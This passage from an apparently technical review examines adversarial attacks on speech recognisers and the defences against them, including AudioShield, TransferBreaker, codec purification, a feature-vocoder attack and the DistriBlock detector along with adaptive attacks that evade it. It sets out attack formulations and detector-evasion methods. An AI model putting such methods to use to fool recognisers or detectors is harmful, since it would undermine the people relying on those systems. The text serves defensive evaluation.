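| Google | 90.6% | 90.1% | 62.7% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 82.5% | 50.3% |
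| iFLYTEK | 80.1% | 88.8% | 74.6% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 87.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 99.5% | 70.4% |
| MooER | 80.0% | 98.3% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% | 96.8% | 66.5% |

The four commercial services had word error rates below 5% on unaltered speech. The recogniser's language model evidently did not enable it to reconstruct the sentences from context.

The table covers only the perturbation made with "open the door". On iFLYTEK, the average over ten phrases was 70.6%, and the result for "take a picture" was 55.9%. The average is the better guide there because AudioShield is supposed to choose a perturbation at random. The main results also do not include speech passed through VITS without a perturbation, so they do not show how many errors the resynthesis causes by itself. It cannot cause all of them, because larger perturbations protected more recordings.

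### Speech quality and delay

The researchers estimated speech quality with NISQA, a network that scores recordings from 1 to 5. AudioShield scored 2.45, compared with 1.33 to 1.71 for three earlier methods and 3.99 for unaltered speech. In a user study with 49 valid responses, people gave AudioShield an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the earlier methods 1.16 to 1.56. Participants rated only how good the clips sounded. They were not asked to write down the words, which would have tested whether the speech was clear enough to understand on a phone call.

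Jin and colleagues also prove a result meant to guarantee the quality. If the decoder's output changes by at most *a* times as much as the code, then the probability that no audio sample changes by more than *r* is at least

$$1 - \min\left(1,\; \frac{a^2 \tau}{r^2}\right)$$

They used τ = 0.5. For *r* = 0.1, a tenth of full scale, the expression is zero unless *a* is below 0.14, so the decoder would have to shrink every change to less than a seventh of its size. Without a value for *a*, the theorem guarantees nothing about AudioShield. Small differences between samples are also a poor measure of how speech sounds.

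AudioShield took 409 milliseconds to process speech in a live test, compared with about 6 milliseconds for methods that only add noise. The researchers consider this acceptable, but the delay is noticeable in conversation and adds to the normal delay of a call. In that test, the whole system protected eight or nine of ten clips on each commercial service. Over Zoom, the average protection rate was 80%, and 36 listeners rated the sound 3.61.

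Results varied more in another test with three speakers, three locations and two kinds of device. The number of protected clips ranged from two out of ten to all ten.

### Limits of protection by perturbation

A success rate of 80% leaves one sentence in five mostly readable, which may be enough to reveal what a call is about. The eavesdropper can also store the recordings and run other recognisers on them later, and AudioShield fails if any one of these can transcribe the speech. Smoothing and resampling the audio did not restore the transcripts, but Jin and colleagues did not test a recogniser trained on AudioShield's output.

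They say users must apply for permission and promise not to misuse the system, but they also published the code under a licence that lets anyone use it. Protected speech played aloud could interfere with other people's captioning software, so they recommend that the person receiving the call wear headphones.

Medical recordings need more selective protection. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) aims to hide the words and the speaker's identity while preserving the rhythm and intonation that help doctors detect dementia.

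### How comparable are the success rates?

Each group defined success to suit its own purpose.

| Attack | What counted as success | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| KENKU | At least one file per command gives the exact text | 10 of 10 commands on five services |
| ZQ-Attack | At least one file per command gives the exact text | 10 of 10 commands on four services |
| TransAudio, replacing an English word | The new word appears | 3% to 6% on three services |
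| Carlini and Wagner with WavLM features | More than half the characters are wrong | 39% and 62% on two services |
| AudioShield | At least half the characters are wrong | 78% to 91% on four services |

The same attack can get different results depending on how success is defined. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded zero times out of ten on Alibaba's service when Wu et al. and Fang et al. required an exact command. It succeeded 12.5% of the time when Jin et al. required only wrong characters in the transcript, although their version of the attack was also unusually loud.

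In the AudioShield tests, the researchers excluded recordings for which a service returned an empty transcript. This may understate the protection, because an empty transcript is a complete success for a caller who wants privacy. It also removes some failures in which the earlier, noisier methods produced no readable text, which affects the comparison between methods.

Services also change without notice. KENKU succeeded with all ten commands on Alibaba in 2023 and with none when Fang and colleagues tried it about a year later. They suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser. In the same retest, KENKU still succeeded with all ten commands on Azure and eight of ten on Tencent. Differences in the two groups' attack setups could also explain part of the change, and nobody can now repeat the original test on the old service.

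### What vendors have done

Wu and colleagues noticed that recognition services had begun to hide their confidence scores. Hiding the scores blocks attacks that depend on them, but not KENKU, which uses only the transcribed text. Query limits would hinder Occam but would not affect ZQ-Attack or AudioShield.

All three groups reported their results to the companies. Jin and colleagues received thanks, and Google and Amazon confirmed that the group could use their services for research. None of the three papers mentions a fix. Alibaba has at least studied the problem, since all but one of the TransAudio researchers worked there and their targets included Alibaba's own service. It is unknown whether that work was related to KENKU's later failure against Alibaba's service.

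Companies have restricted access more clearly in speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. According to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), Microsoft's Azure and Amazon had limited their speaker-recognition services by early 2025 to prevent misuse. The researchers could not get permission from two smaller vendors to test an attack, so they used public models. Similar limits on transcription services would make attacks harder to develop, but would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a vendor had fixed a vulnerability.

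## Defences: adversarial fine-tuning, filtering and detection

A developer can train a recogniser on attacked recordings, clean the audio before recognition, or look for signs of an attack in the model's output. Most of these defences do well against attacks that do not account for them. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and includes it in the optimisation, is a much harder test.

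### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the model transcribes the attacked recording correctly. This changes the model, so the next round needs new perturbations. Ordinary training on noisy speech uses the same outer minimisation but picks the noise at random.

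If ε is a small limit on each sample, the inner maximum is roughly

$$L_\theta(x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_n \left|\frac{\partial L_\theta}{\partial x_n}\right|$$

because the attacker moves every sample by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Adversarial training therefore lowers the model's total sensitivity to its input as well as its ordinary loss.

Searching for adversarial perturbations slows training. In *TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, ten PGD steps per recording raised the time for one pass through 30 hours of speech from 0.42 to 2.91 hours on Whisper medium. Prescott and colleagues also point out that the protection typically covers only the range of perturbations used in training.

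### From a public model to its private copies

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker cannot see the private model's parameters but can download the public model it came from. *TransferBreaker* tested how much that helps. The researchers started from four public models:

- Whisper medium
- Whisper large-v3-turbo
- Wav2Vec2 Large XLSR, a version pretrained on many languages
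- MMS-1B, a CTC model with about a billion parameters from a project that covers more than 1,000 languages

Public models were each fine-tuned on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, which gave 12 private models. Untargeted perturbations were then computed on the public models, without querying the private ones, using 50 steps of PGD with momentum and an SNR of at least 27 dB. These perturbations were then tested on the private models.

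The average WER of the copies rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

The paper describes the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a white-box one, but it does not report a white-box attack on the ordinary fine-tuned copies, which would be the direct comparison. The public models averaged 136% under the same perturbations, so fine-tuning removed some of the damage.

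Whisper often produced text that was not in the audio. For a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, it output a subtitling credit and a message thanking the viewer for watching. The CTC models instead broke words into misspelled fragments. These errors are easier to notice than Whisper's, because an invented transcript gives the reader no sign that anything went wrong.

### The three parts of TransferBreaker

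Standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. It protects against perturbations computed on the private model, but this attacker does not have that model. TransferBreaker instead trains the private model on perturbations computed on the frozen public model, because the attacker will use those.

That leaves the private model exposed to an attacker who builds a closer surrogate. The second part of the remedy therefore computes some perturbations on both models at once. At step *j* of *n*, it follows the combined gradient

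$$g_j = \left(1 - \frac{j}{2n}\right)\frac{g_{\text{pub}}}{\|g_{\text{pub}}\|_1} + \frac{j}{2n}\,\frac{g_{\text{priv}}}{\|g_{\text{priv}}\|_1}$$

With ten steps, the private model's share of the weight grows from 5% to 50%. The aim is to find perturbations that fool both models, because a perturbation computed on any surrogate succeeds only if it transfers.

The third part is a penalty on the encoder's output. If *f* is the private model, *h* its encoder's output (*d* numbers) and $h_{\text{pub}}$ the public encoder's output, training minimises

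$$L(f(x),\, y) + 4\,L(f(x+\delta),\, y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h(x+\delta) - h_{\text{pub}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The last term pulls the private encoder's output for attacked speech towards the public encoder's output for the clean original. Each perturbation δ comes from either the public model alone or the combined gradient, with equal probability.

The table shows each part's contribution as average WERs for Whisper medium, Wav2Vec2 and MMS-1B in Polish and Portuguese. The informed attacker has trained a surrogate with the full TransferBreaker procedure.

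| Fine-tuning method | No attack | Attack computed on the public model | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Public-model perturbations | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same with the encoder penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Public-model and combined perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three parts | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

A developer worried only about attackers who use the public model would do best without the combined perturbations. Adding them makes the defence about three points weaker against those attackers but about thirteen points stronger against an informed one.

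Across all 12 models, the full method lowered the WER under attack to 27.8%. On clean speech, it raised the WER from 16.4% to 18.9%, still below the public models' average of 24.5%. This loss of accuracy may disappear on poorer recordings. In Polish, the three models in the table averaged a WER of 13.2% on clean speech with TransferBreaker and 10.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. After compression for a mobile phone call, TransferBreaker had the lower WER, at 19.3% against 22.3%.

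Training took about twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on Whisper medium, but the finished model runs at the same speed.

### When the attacker knows more

The informed attacker in the table trained the surrogate on audiobooks because the private training data were unavailable. *TransferBreaker* also tested attackers with more knowledge. The averages below are for Whisper medium and Wav2Vec2 in Polish and Portuguese, all protected by the full method.

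| What the attacker has | Average WER |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17.0% |
| The public model | 25.9% |
| The public model and the defence procedure | 44.6% |
| The same, plus the private training data | 49.1% |
| The private model's parameters | 57.8% |

The attacker with the private data trained a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random seed, but still did about nine points less damage than an attacker with the target's parameters. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gives some protection, but an attacker with only the published method and other public recordings can still make the system get more than four words in ten wrong.

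TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning also shrinks as the attacker knows more. It was 15 points against the public-model attack across all 12 models, two points against the informed attacker, and zero against an attacker who had the parameters. The researchers give no error bars, so the two-point advantage could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried seven stronger attacks on the public model, including PGD with 1,000 steps, and none raised the WER by more than four points over their own attack. All these tests used digital files and untargeted perturbations fitted to each recording. The researchers did not test targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a transcript the attacker chose. A model that always transcribed correctly would resist such attacks, but one with a 27.8% error rate might not.

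### Filtering and rebuilding the audio

Cleaning the input takes less work than adversarial fine-tuning because it doesn't require changing the model. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, is among the simplest methods. Wong and Shen suggest it in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) as a defence against sounds that suppress Whisper's output. In tests by Liao and colleagues on Whisper small, such a filter reduced the WER under the muting attack from 99.52% to 7.52%, though it raised the WER on clean speech from 4.75% to 6.45%.

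A neural codec, a compression program built from neural networks, rebuilds the sound more thoroughly. Its encoder turns the audio into vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a codebook. A second codebook encodes the error left by the first, and so on. A perturbation has no effect on the rebuilt sound if it is too small to change which entries are nearest.

Prescott and colleagues tested audio codecs as a defence against PGD attacks that did not account for the codec, with the perturbation limited to 0.001 per sample. The neural codecs EnCodec, DAC and Mimi cut Whisper base's WER from 38.46% to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus left it at about 19%. On wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the WER from 10.06% to about 17%, while the neural codecs lowered it to between 5% and 6.3%.

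An adaptive attacker needs a gradient through the codebook, which is difficult to get because the nearest entry stays the same until it suddenly switches. One common workaround computes the gradient as if the codec's output equalled its input. With this workaround and a limit of 0.005, the attack raised Whisper's WER to only 7.10% with EnCodec, whereas the attack that ignored EnCodec had reached 10.53% with a limit of 0.001. An attack that accounts for the codec and is allowed larger changes should do at least as well, so the optimisation must have failed.

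Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. If *r* is the vector and $e_j$ an entry, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}$$

Lowering τ during the attack brought the average gradually closer to the codec's real choice. The attack then did much more damage when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. Intermediate numbers, which had seemed to work best, lost most of their advantage. Some of the protection had come from making the attack hard to compute rather than from removing the perturbation.

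Diffusion purifiers add noise to the audio, then use a generative network to reconstruct clean sound. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes AudioPure as a method for single-word commands and WavePurifier as an extension to longer speech. In the *TransferBreaker* tests, another diffusion purifier worked poorly on Portuguese sentences. It lowered fine-tuned Whisper medium's WER under the public-model attack from 83.6% to 54.4% but raised it on clean speech from 12.5% to 29.4%. TransferBreaker's own figures were 21.7% under attack and 15.1% on clean speech. AudioPure did much better in English tests by Liao and colleagues, so the result may depend on the purifier, the language or the attack.

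### The feature-vocoder attack

Most of these defences assume that the attacker adds a faint sound to the recording. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues described an attack that changes the speech's features and generates the whole recording again:

$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

*E* is the WavLM speech encoder and *V* is HiFi-GAN, a vocoder. Over 50 steps, the attack adjusts δ to make the correct transcript less probable, with penalties for jittery features and for energy above 6,000 Hz. AudioShield works similarly but uses one fixed perturbation for every recording.

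Liao and colleagues computed all their attacks on an undefended Whisper small, then tested the resulting recordings on defended versions of the model. The table gives WERs on 999 LibriSpeech recordings. VMI-FGSM is a stronger variant of PGD, and WaveGuard is a defence based on audio transformations.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
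| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.45% | 6.76% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 16.28% | 15.47% | 8.38% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.04% | 55.36% | 42.38% |
| Muting sound | 99.52% | 6.11% | 7.52% | 7.62% | 6.80% |
| Feature-vocoder | 75.43% | 71.26% | 68.39% | 57.03% | 70.86% |

Adversarial training reduced the WER under PGD from 61.06% to 8.69%, almost as low as without an attack. But the perturbations were made for the undefended model, so the 8.69% measures how well they transferred and is little guide to how the defended model would perform against an attacker who has its parameters. Even without access to the defended model, VMI-FGSM raised its WER to 30.29% in the same test. In the TransferBreaker tests, an attacker with the parameters of adversarially trained models raised their WER to between 54% and 62%, although the languages and most of the models differed.

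The feature-vocoder attack lost only about four points to adversarial training. Three variants of the training did no better than about 67%. Mandarin results were similar, with a character error rate of 66.57% after adversarial training, compared with 15.08% under PGD. (The AudioPure results for Mandarin look unreliable, since they show more errors on clean speech than under the muting attack.)

The same recordings also caused transcription errors in other models. Without a defence, the word error rate (WER) was 52.96% for Whisper large, 39.80% for HuBERT and 42.12% for Wav2Vec2. The attack remained effective on the defended versions of Whisper large, and HuBERT's WER stayed above 30% with every defence. A low-pass filter raised Wav2Vec2's WER to 48.24%.

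Liao and colleagues also played attacked versions of 100 sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate (WER) was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings played the same way. They kept the volume fixed and do not report the distance between the loudspeaker and the phones.

### Is the change small?

The limit on δ keeps the change to the features within a tenth of their overall size, but it doesn't limit the change to the sound wave, because the vocoder generates every sample anew. Liao and colleagues give no SNR for the result. An SNR would be hard to interpret, because a vocoder can shift the sound wave slightly, and even a harmless delay counts as noise in the calculation.

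The change seems small to the ear. On three automatic scales of speech quality, the attacked recordings scored 2.95, against 3.07 for the originals, 3.53 against 3.71, and 3.59 against 3.76. The PGD recordings scored lower than both on all three scales. Ten volunteers judged the original and attacked clips indistinguishable in 86% of pairs, and they heard no significant distortion in 92% of the attacked clips played alone. The listening test apparently included no pairs of identical clips as a control.

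A second possibility is that the vocoder itself caused the errors. Liao and colleagues do not report resynthesis with δ set to zero. In their closest test, they removed the part of the objective that attacks the transcript and kept only the penalties for unnatural sound. Whisper small's WER was then 6.6%, about two points above its normal rate, so resynthesis explains very little of the 75.43%. They report no such figure for HuBERT, Wav2Vec2 or the defended models. An increase in WER of a few points would not change these models' results much, but a vocoder can affect some models more than others.

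The volunteers also transcribed the attacked recordings, with an error rate of 5.47%. Their error rate on the originals is missing, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused, but it added at most 5.47 percentage points. The words remained clear to people, while Whisper got most of them wrong. The transcription test didn't measure whether a listener would notice the resynthesis, which the comparison of pairs tested.

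The attack exposes a gap in these defences. The adversarial training covered small additions to the sound wave, and resynthesised speech lies outside that range, so the attack does not show that the training fails at what it was designed to do. The obvious response would be to train on resynthesised examples. Liao and colleagues recommend defences that take account of speech features but did not test any.

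### DistriBlock: detecting uncertainty

A detector flags suspicious recordings without changing the transcript. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) reasoned that an attack should make the recogniser less certain. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the faintest perturbation that works, which may make the wanted tokens only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

At each output step *t*, a recogniser gives every token *i* a probability $p_t(i)$. One measure of its uncertainty is the entropy:

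$$H_t = -\sum_i p_t(i) \log p_t(i)$$

DistriBlock computes the entropy of the token probabilities at each step, their median, maximum and minimum, and two measures of how much they change from one step to the next. For two tokens, the entropy is 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when both are 50%. DistriBlock then takes the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each of the six measures over the recording, which gives 24 scores.

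The simplest version fits a normal distribution to a single score on ordinary recordings and flags any recording whose score would be improbable under that distribution. It needs no examples of attacks. The mean of the median probabilities worked best overall, although Pizarro and colleagues could not explain why. Mean entropy was about as good.

One study tested detection on seven recognisers in four languages. It measured detection by the probability that a random attacked recording looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the average was 0.99 against clean speech and 0.97 against noisy speech. Untargeted attacks were harder to detect, with averages of 0.87 for PGD and 0.60 for a genetic algorithm that caused fewer errors.

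Even a good detector raises many false alarms if attacks are rare. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for a threshold that wrongly flags at most 1% of ordinary recordings. If one recording in 10,000 were an attack, that rate would still mean up to 100 false alarms for each attack.

### Evading the detector

Pizarro and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack that penalises scores unlike those of ordinary speech. It still produced the target sentence nearly every time, and the simple detector's accuracy fell to 45%, no better than guessing. But the perturbations became much louder. By Carlini and Wagner's peak measure, the averages for the seven recognisers rose from 31–54 dB below the speech to 5–18 dB below it.

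The extra noise let Pizarro and colleagues add a second check. They transcribed each recording before and after filtering out noise, and flagged those whose transcript changed a lot. This classified 88% to 97% of recordings correctly on average, depending on the version of the detector. The attacker in this test did not know about the filter. One who did could include it in the optimisation too, but would probably have to add still more noise.

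In a 2026 follow-up, Pizarro and colleagues ran models at three numerical precisions and compared the transcripts. They also retested DistriBlock on Whisper, where its detection score was between 0.94 and 0.99. Adaptive attacks on German CTC models lowered the score to about 0.69. These attacks also defeated a detector that combined the entropies at all three precisions, but only by adding noise that anyone would hear, with a segmental SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB.

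Comparing precisions seems less useful against untargeted attacks. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Whisper small's WER under PGD was 45.62% with a defence labelled "PVP Vote", which is probably based on the same method.

Some models may stay confident when an attack succeeds. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked the audio input of models that answer questions about videos. One attack succeeded 96% of the time, but the model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. These models are not speech recognisers, but the result is a reason to test DistriBlock on recognisers built around large language models before relying on it there.

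### Which attackers each defence covers

| Defence | Covers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Faint added perturbations computed on an undefended model | Much of the damage from an attacker with the parameters; resynthesised speech |
| TransferBreaker | An attacker who has only the public model | Much of the damage from an attacker who trains a similar surrogate |
| Filters, codecs and purifiers | Many attackers who ignore the defence | Attackers who optimise through it; resynthesised speech |
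| DistriBlock | Targeted attacks with a faint perturbation | Many untargeted attacks; adaptive attackers who can accept audible noise |

TransferBreaker suits a company with a private copy of Whisper, whose most likely attacker has only the public weights. DistriBlock suits a voice assistant better, because a forced command does more harm there than a garbled one. A system could use both, since TransferBreaker changes the training and DistriBlock only examines the output. No one has published a test of either defence against the feature-vocoder attack. TransferBreaker trains only on added perturbations, so there is little reason to expect it to resist resynthesised speech better than the adversarially trained models did.

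## Why training on large, noisy corpora helps, and against what

Most defences against attacks change the recogniser or the audio it receives. Whisper tolerates ordinary noise without any of these defences. OpenAI attributed this to the variety of Whisper's training audio, but the model also differs from older recognisers in size, input and decoder. It is much less tolerant of perturbations that an attacker has computed.

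### Whisper's first noise tests

In 2022, Radford and colleagues added white noise or the sound of a crowded pub to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve had been pretrained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and the other two on a mixture that included it. Many of them beat Whisper at 40 dB SNR, but their errors rose faster than Whisper's as the noise grew, and Whisper beat them all when the pub noise brought the SNR below 10 dB.

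In another comparison, Wav2Vec2 Large and Whisper large-v2 both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings, but on 13 other test sets Wav2Vec2 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Accuracy on audiobooks therefore doesn't explain Whisper's advantage. Whisper large-v2's size might, since it has about five times as many parameters, but the smallest Whisper, with 39 million, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other test sets despite a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech.

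Radford and colleagues also trained medium-sized models on parts of Whisper's corpus. The average English WER was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 14.4% with 13,621, 10.9% with 54,486 and 9.9% with all 681,070. The last increase in data, more than twelvefold, lowered the WER by one percentage point. For English, then, a varied corpus can be much smaller than Whisper's and still give most of the benefit. There is no matching experiment with an equally large corpus of one kind of speech, so these results don't show how much the variety itself contributes.

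### Separating the candidate causes

*Speech Robust Bench* allows closer comparisons because Shah and colleagues applied the same distortions to many recognisers. Whisper large-v2 lost the least accuracy on average when no attacker was involved. The table gives results on LibriSpeech, with increases in percentage points. The original heading describes these increases as adjusted for difficulty, but one matches an unadjusted figure in the paper's text. In the table, "echo" includes room impulse responses.

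| Model | Input | Output design | WER, clean | Added by background noise | Added by echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Spectrogram | Encoder-decoder | 3.9% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Canary | Spectrogram | Encoder-decoder | 1.7% | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | Spectrogram | Transducer | 1.6% | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | Spectrogram | CTC | 2.0% | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| HuBERT XLarge | Raw samples | CTC | 2.1% | 11.1 | 14.7 |
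| MMS-1B | Raw samples | CTC | 15.4% | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| SpeechT5 | Raw samples | Encoder-decoder | 7.2% | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| DeepSpeech | Spectrogram | CTC | 15.1% | 26.2 | 46.2 |

Variety of training audio is the best-supported explanation. NVIDIA's Canary has the same kind of input and decoder as Whisper medium, more parameters and a lower WER on clean audio, but echo degraded its performance more than twice as much. It was trained on 85,000 hours, an eighth of Whisper's total. Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's corpus contained film soundtracks, music and recordings from many kinds of room. Training hours had little effect in their benchmark, but this does not count against variety, because the total for HuBERT XLarge includes 60,000 hours of audiobooks, which contain little noise.

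Within a model family, larger models are more robust. Background noise added 6.6 points to Whisper base's word error rate (WER) and 2.0 to large-v2's. Filters, resampling and changes in volume added 63.6 points to base's WER and 6.9 to large-v2's. The same distortions added only 18.2 points to HuBERT XLarge's WER, so Whisper's varied training didn't make up for base's small size against every distortion. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions* (Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, 2026) also found that larger models were generally more robust, but that changes in timing and pitch still caused errors.

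The type of input seems less important. DeepSpeech takes a spectrogram, as Whisper does, yet noise raised its error rate by 26.2 points. MMS-1B takes raw samples, and its error rate rose by only 5.5 points. HuBERT XLarge also takes raw samples and is almost the same size as MMS-1B, but noise raised its error rate by twice as much. MMS-1B's training covered many more languages and speakers. However, MMS-1B made far more errors than HuBERT on clean speech and lost more accuracy on meetings recorded from a distance, so this comparison is weak evidence that broader training helps.

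The two versions of Parakeet, another NVIDIA family, come close to a controlled test of the decoder's effect. The transducer version uses the text it has already produced and the CTC version does not, yet noise reduced their accuracy by almost the same amount. SpeechT5, which has a full encoder-decoder, did worst in the table. A decoder that uses context is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tolerating noise.

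Clean accuracy does not fully predict robustness. Parakeet's CTC version and HuBERT XLarge each have about a billion parameters and almost the same clean WER, but noise degraded HuBERT's performance nearly four times as much. Shah and colleagues did find that more accurate models tended to be more robust, but the relationship was much weaker under attack.

Scores on clean audio can also be misleading. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recognisers on European Parliament recordings whose official transcripts contain mistakes. The six with the lowest WER reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes, although the audio contradicted them. The less accurate models reproduced at most 10%. Several models still reproduced mistakes after the researchers added noise or echo, so models may also gain from this behaviour on robustness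 tests made by distorting a public benchmark.

All these comparisons use finished models that differ in several ways at once. To separate the causes, someone would have to train one design from scratch twice, once on transcribed audiobooks and once on the same amount of varied recordings, then repeat both runs with a different input, decoder and size. Each version would need several random seeds, because training runs can differ by chance.

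### What Whisper keeps of the background sound

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found that Whisper retains information about background noise through to its last layer, though one might expect a robust recogniser to discard it early and pass on only the speech. They froze several recognisers and trained a single linear layer on each one's internal representations to identify 50 environmental sounds. In the other recognisers, including HuBERT and a Wav2Vec2 model designed for robustness, the deeper layers contained less information about the sound. With representations from Whisper's last layer, the added linear layer still identified the correct sound 87% of the time.

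Gong and colleagues then compared how easily each sound could be identified from Whisper's representations with how much it damaged speech recognition, measured as the rise in WER when the SNR fell from 20 to −10 dB. Sounds that were hard to identify nearly always did a lot of damage. Easily identified sounds tended to do less, though some still did serious damage, as one would expect of noises that cover the same frequencies as speech. Gong and colleagues therefore describe recognising a sound as necessary but not sufficient for resisting it. They conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and uses that information when transcribing the words.

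This evidence is correlational. A linear layer can show that information about the sound is present, but not that the decoder uses it. Whisper's training also provides another explanation for why the information is kept, since OpenAI included segments without speech, for which the model has to output a special no-speech token. A direct test would remove the information from the encoder's output and check whether accuracy falls more on noisy speech than on clean speech. Gong and colleagues add that discarding noise is still a practical aim for models trained on small corpora.

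If Whisper's robustness to noise comes from its large, noisy training corpus, that also suggests why the robustness does not extend to attacks. The corpus presumably had many examples of people talking over music or traffic, with transcripts from which the model could learn what to ignore, but it cannot have contained perturbations computed from the finished model's parameters.

### Accents and acoustics in October 2026

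Newer recognisers still lose much of their accuracy in difficult conditions. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank NatWest, tested 11 model configurations on 2,919 spoken questions about personal finances. The 90 speakers included Scottish, southern English and non-British groups. The average WER was 6.0% on clean recordings, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with other people talking. It reached 28.6% in a combined condition that simulated different devices, audio compression and quieter speech.

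| Model | Average WER, all conditions | Range across accent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, whole recording | 11.1% | 10.2–11.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, one-second chunks | 15.2% | 12.8–22.2% |
| Cohere | 15.3% | 14.5–16.1% |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.1% | 15.2–16.7% |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.5% | 15.4–17.1% |
| Parakeet | 16.6% | 15.5–18.2% |
| Whisper Turbo | 16.7% | 14.9–18.2% |
| Nemotron | 18.2% | 17.4–19.7% |

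Haq and colleagues report that Whisper Turbo had the steepest collapse in any condition, with a WER of 29% in the combined condition. That is barely above the average of 28.6%, and Qwen3-ASR did better than most, so some other model must have had a WER at least as high.

The researchers attribute the differences in robustness to training data rather than architecture, but their results support this only in part. Fine-tuning on British financial queries, recorded under telephone-like conditions, lowered Nemotron's WER by 2.1 points and Parakeet's by 0.1. The new data matched the test in accent, vocabulary and sound quality, so Nemotron's gain could come from any of these. Changing only how Qwen3-ASR received the audio had a larger effect than fine-tuning had on either model. Feeding it one-second chunks raised its WER by 4.1 points, mostly because of errors on Scottish speech.

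Qwen3-ASR's lead is consistent with the case for varied data, since Lebryk and colleagues put the Qwen models' training audio at 40 million hours. But the model was also one of the largest in the test, and Haq and colleagues did not test any attacks.

### Training with noise, tested against an attack

In a more controlled experiment in 2024, Pizzi and colleagues trained four SpeechBrain architectures on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech under three conditions: unaltered speech, speech with small speed changes, and speech with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 recordings per model. The table compares the unaltered condition with the full set of changes. The last column compares peaks, so a lower figure means a louder perturbation.

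| Architecture | WER on noisy speech | Attack success | Perturbation below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB |
| Recurrent, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB |
| Wav2Vec2 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB |

Training with noise improved robustness to the attack, but mainly on the two recurrent models, which were also the two that became much better at recognising noisy speech. On these models, the attacker needed a perturbation with about one and a half times the amplitude required without noise training. The Wav2Vec2 model started from pretrained weights, so the extra training had less to change.

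Chance in training may account for some of this, because Pizzi and colleagues seem to have trained each version only once. When they trained Wav2Vec2 with changes of speed alone, the attack needed a perturbation almost 6 dB louder, but this gain in robustness disappeared when they added noise and reverberation. Their recommendation to use noise augmentation routinely is still sensible, because the augmentation improved recognition of noisy speech on all four architectures and never made the attack much easier.

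### How both results can hold

Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's training data did not protect it from untargeted attacks. Of the four architectures in Pizzi and colleagues' study, the Transformer is the closest to Whisper, and it also gained almost no protection, so the two papers contradict each other less than they seem to.

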